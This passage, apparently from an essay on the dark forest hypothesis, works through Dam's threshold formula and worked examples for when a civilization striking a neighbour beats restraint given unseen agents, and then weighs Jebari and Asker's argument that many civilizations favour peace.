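Let m be the margin, in expected steps, by which the favoured course beats an alternative if no unseen agent acts. Let a be the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and n the number of steps after the first. Nothing that unseen agents do can affect whether the agent is there for the first two steps, so only the last n − 1 are at stake. In the worst case, the favoured course provokes an attack that is almost certain to succeed, while the alternative would have brought help good enough to carry the agent through every remaining step. The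 favoured course then loses almost a(n − 1) steps. If w is the probability that an unseen agent acts, the favoured course is sure to remain better as long as the expected gain covers that loss:

(1 − w)m ≥ w × a(n − 1)

Rearranging gives Dam's threshold:

w ≤ m/(m + a(n − 1))

In Dam's example of a neighbour that is certain to attack, the neighbour's attacks succeed 99% of the time, the agent's own strikes succeed 90% of the time, and a is 0.9. Over two later steps, striking gives 2.63 expected steps and doing neither gives 1.91, so m is 0.722. The threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445.

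| Later steps (n) | Margin for striking (m) | Most that unseen agents could cost, a(n − 1) | Threshold | Threshold if unseen agents never help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls because the benefit of removing one enemy levels off. Even without enemies, the agent has a 10% chance of dying in each step, so removing the neighbour can never add more than about eight steps. The help the agent might lose by striking is not limited in this way.

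The last column shows that the threshold hardly changes with the horizon if unseen agents never help. If their help can raise the chance of surviving a step to at most 95%, Dam's more general formula gives a threshold of about 0.30 over two hundred steps instead of 0.039. The smallest figure therefore applies to a civilization that takes seriously the possibility of nearly perfect protectors, as people who believe in a benevolent host presumably do.

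The threshold also depends on how soon an unseen party could reply. If the agent could be sure that no such party was close enough to reply before the fifth later step, the threshold over six steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.768. Dam doesn't think any agent can be sure of this, since it may always have missed someone nearby.

Collaboration holds up better over long horizons. With a neighbour that returns cooperation and makes each later step safe, the threshold for collaborating is 0.459 over sixty later steps. For striking the neighbour that is certain to attack, the formula gives about 0.12 over the same period. The two neighbours are too different for this to prove that cooperation beats violence, but a good partner's contribution keeps growing with time, unlike the benefit of removing an enemy.

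Above the threshold, the favoured course may still be right, depending on what the unseen agents would do. A civilization with good reason to think these agents punish aggressors could reject a strike at a lower probability of interference than a civilization that has no idea how they would respond.

### How a strike can drive off a stronger attacker

Unseen hostile agents can make a strike more dangerous by noticing it, but Dam gives a case in which they make it less dangerous. The neighbour is harmless. A strong hostile agent, whose attack would succeed 99% of the time, has already located the deciding agent. A weak one, whose attack would succeed only 10% of the time, has not. Each hostile agent has a single attack, wants to destroy as much as it can, and has nothing to fear from its victim.

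If the deciding agent does nothing, the strong attacker attacks it, because it expects that attack to be worth 0.891 and an attack elsewhere to be worth only 0.847. If the deciding agent strikes its neighbour, the strike reveals it to the weak attacker, which attacks first. The deciding agent may then be gone before the strong attacker arrives, which lowers the expected value of attacking it to 0.803, so the strong attacker goes elsewhere. Over seven steps, the deciding agent can expect to last 4.87 steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

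The case depends on a narrow range of values. If the other target were worth 0.80, the strong attacker would attack the agent regardless, and the strike would only have added a second enemy. If it were worth 0.90, the strong attacker would have gone elsewhere even without the strike. A collaboration that revealed the agent to the weak attacker could have the same effect as the strike, and by the same logic so might a broadcast. Nobody could plan on this effect without knowing about agents that the case assumes are unseen.

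The example shows that unseen hunters do not always make conspicuous acts more dangerous, which rules out an easy argument for restraint. Each of the three courses is best in some world that fits everything the agent has observed. The agent can be certain that one course is at least as good as another only if it has observed that the other would destroy the agent. Dam therefore writes that the results "recommend no course." Advice that considers only the neighbour has the same weakness whether it favours striking or refraining.

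The same arithmetic applies to the payoff table. Suppose a host outside the four columns could make quiet restraint as much as 100 points worse than open submission. Quiet restraint leads by 6.25 points at equal odds, so it is sure to stay ahead, whatever the unlisted hosts are like, only if their total probability is below 6.25/106.25, or about 6%. Against open expansion, where the lead is 25 points, the limit is 20%. Few people should be 94% sure that four columns cover every host that might exist. Choosing quiet restraint over open submission therefore requires some judgement about what unlisted hosts would probably reward, since a malicious host would be a reason for silence but a zookeeper waiting for a greeting would be a reason to speak up.

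### Whether a crowd favours peace

Jebari and Asker are more willing to say what the unseen agents would do. Their case against striking first begins with the inference that if one civilization is nearby, there are many more. That inference can be strong. Suppose we first think civilizations are equally likely to be rare, with a 0.1% chance of one nearby, or common, with a 50% chance. Once we find one nearby, the odds are 500 to 1 that they are common.

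The next inference, that some mechanism restrains the many civilizations that have not attacked Earth, is doubtful. Earth may have survived because attackers fear witnesses, but it may also have survived because attacks over such distances rarely work or because the other civilizations have not noticed it. If they have not noticed Earth, their failure to attack is not evidence of how they treat the civilizations they find, and they might still destroy those, as the dark forest hypothesis predicts.

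These explanations also support different conduct. If distance makes attacks impractical, posture hardly matters. If attackers fear witnesses, Earth can risk being visible but should never strike. If Earth has escaped notice, it should stay quiet. Refraining from a first strike is reasonable under all three, so Jebari and Asker's conclusion about war is more secure than their argument for it. That conclusion does not extend to broadcasting, on which the explanations differ.

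Dam accepts that there may be many unseen civilizations, but not that their number settles whether they encourage peace. If each of a hundred witnesses had an independent 1% chance of punishing an aggressor, the chance of punishment would be 63%, which would deter most attackers. But the hundred could also include a few that attack anyone who reveals themselves, whether by attacking a neighbour or by befriending it. Unseen civilizations are a reason for peace only if they are more likely to punish violence than to attack those who reveal themselves, and finding a single neighbour would not show which is more likely.
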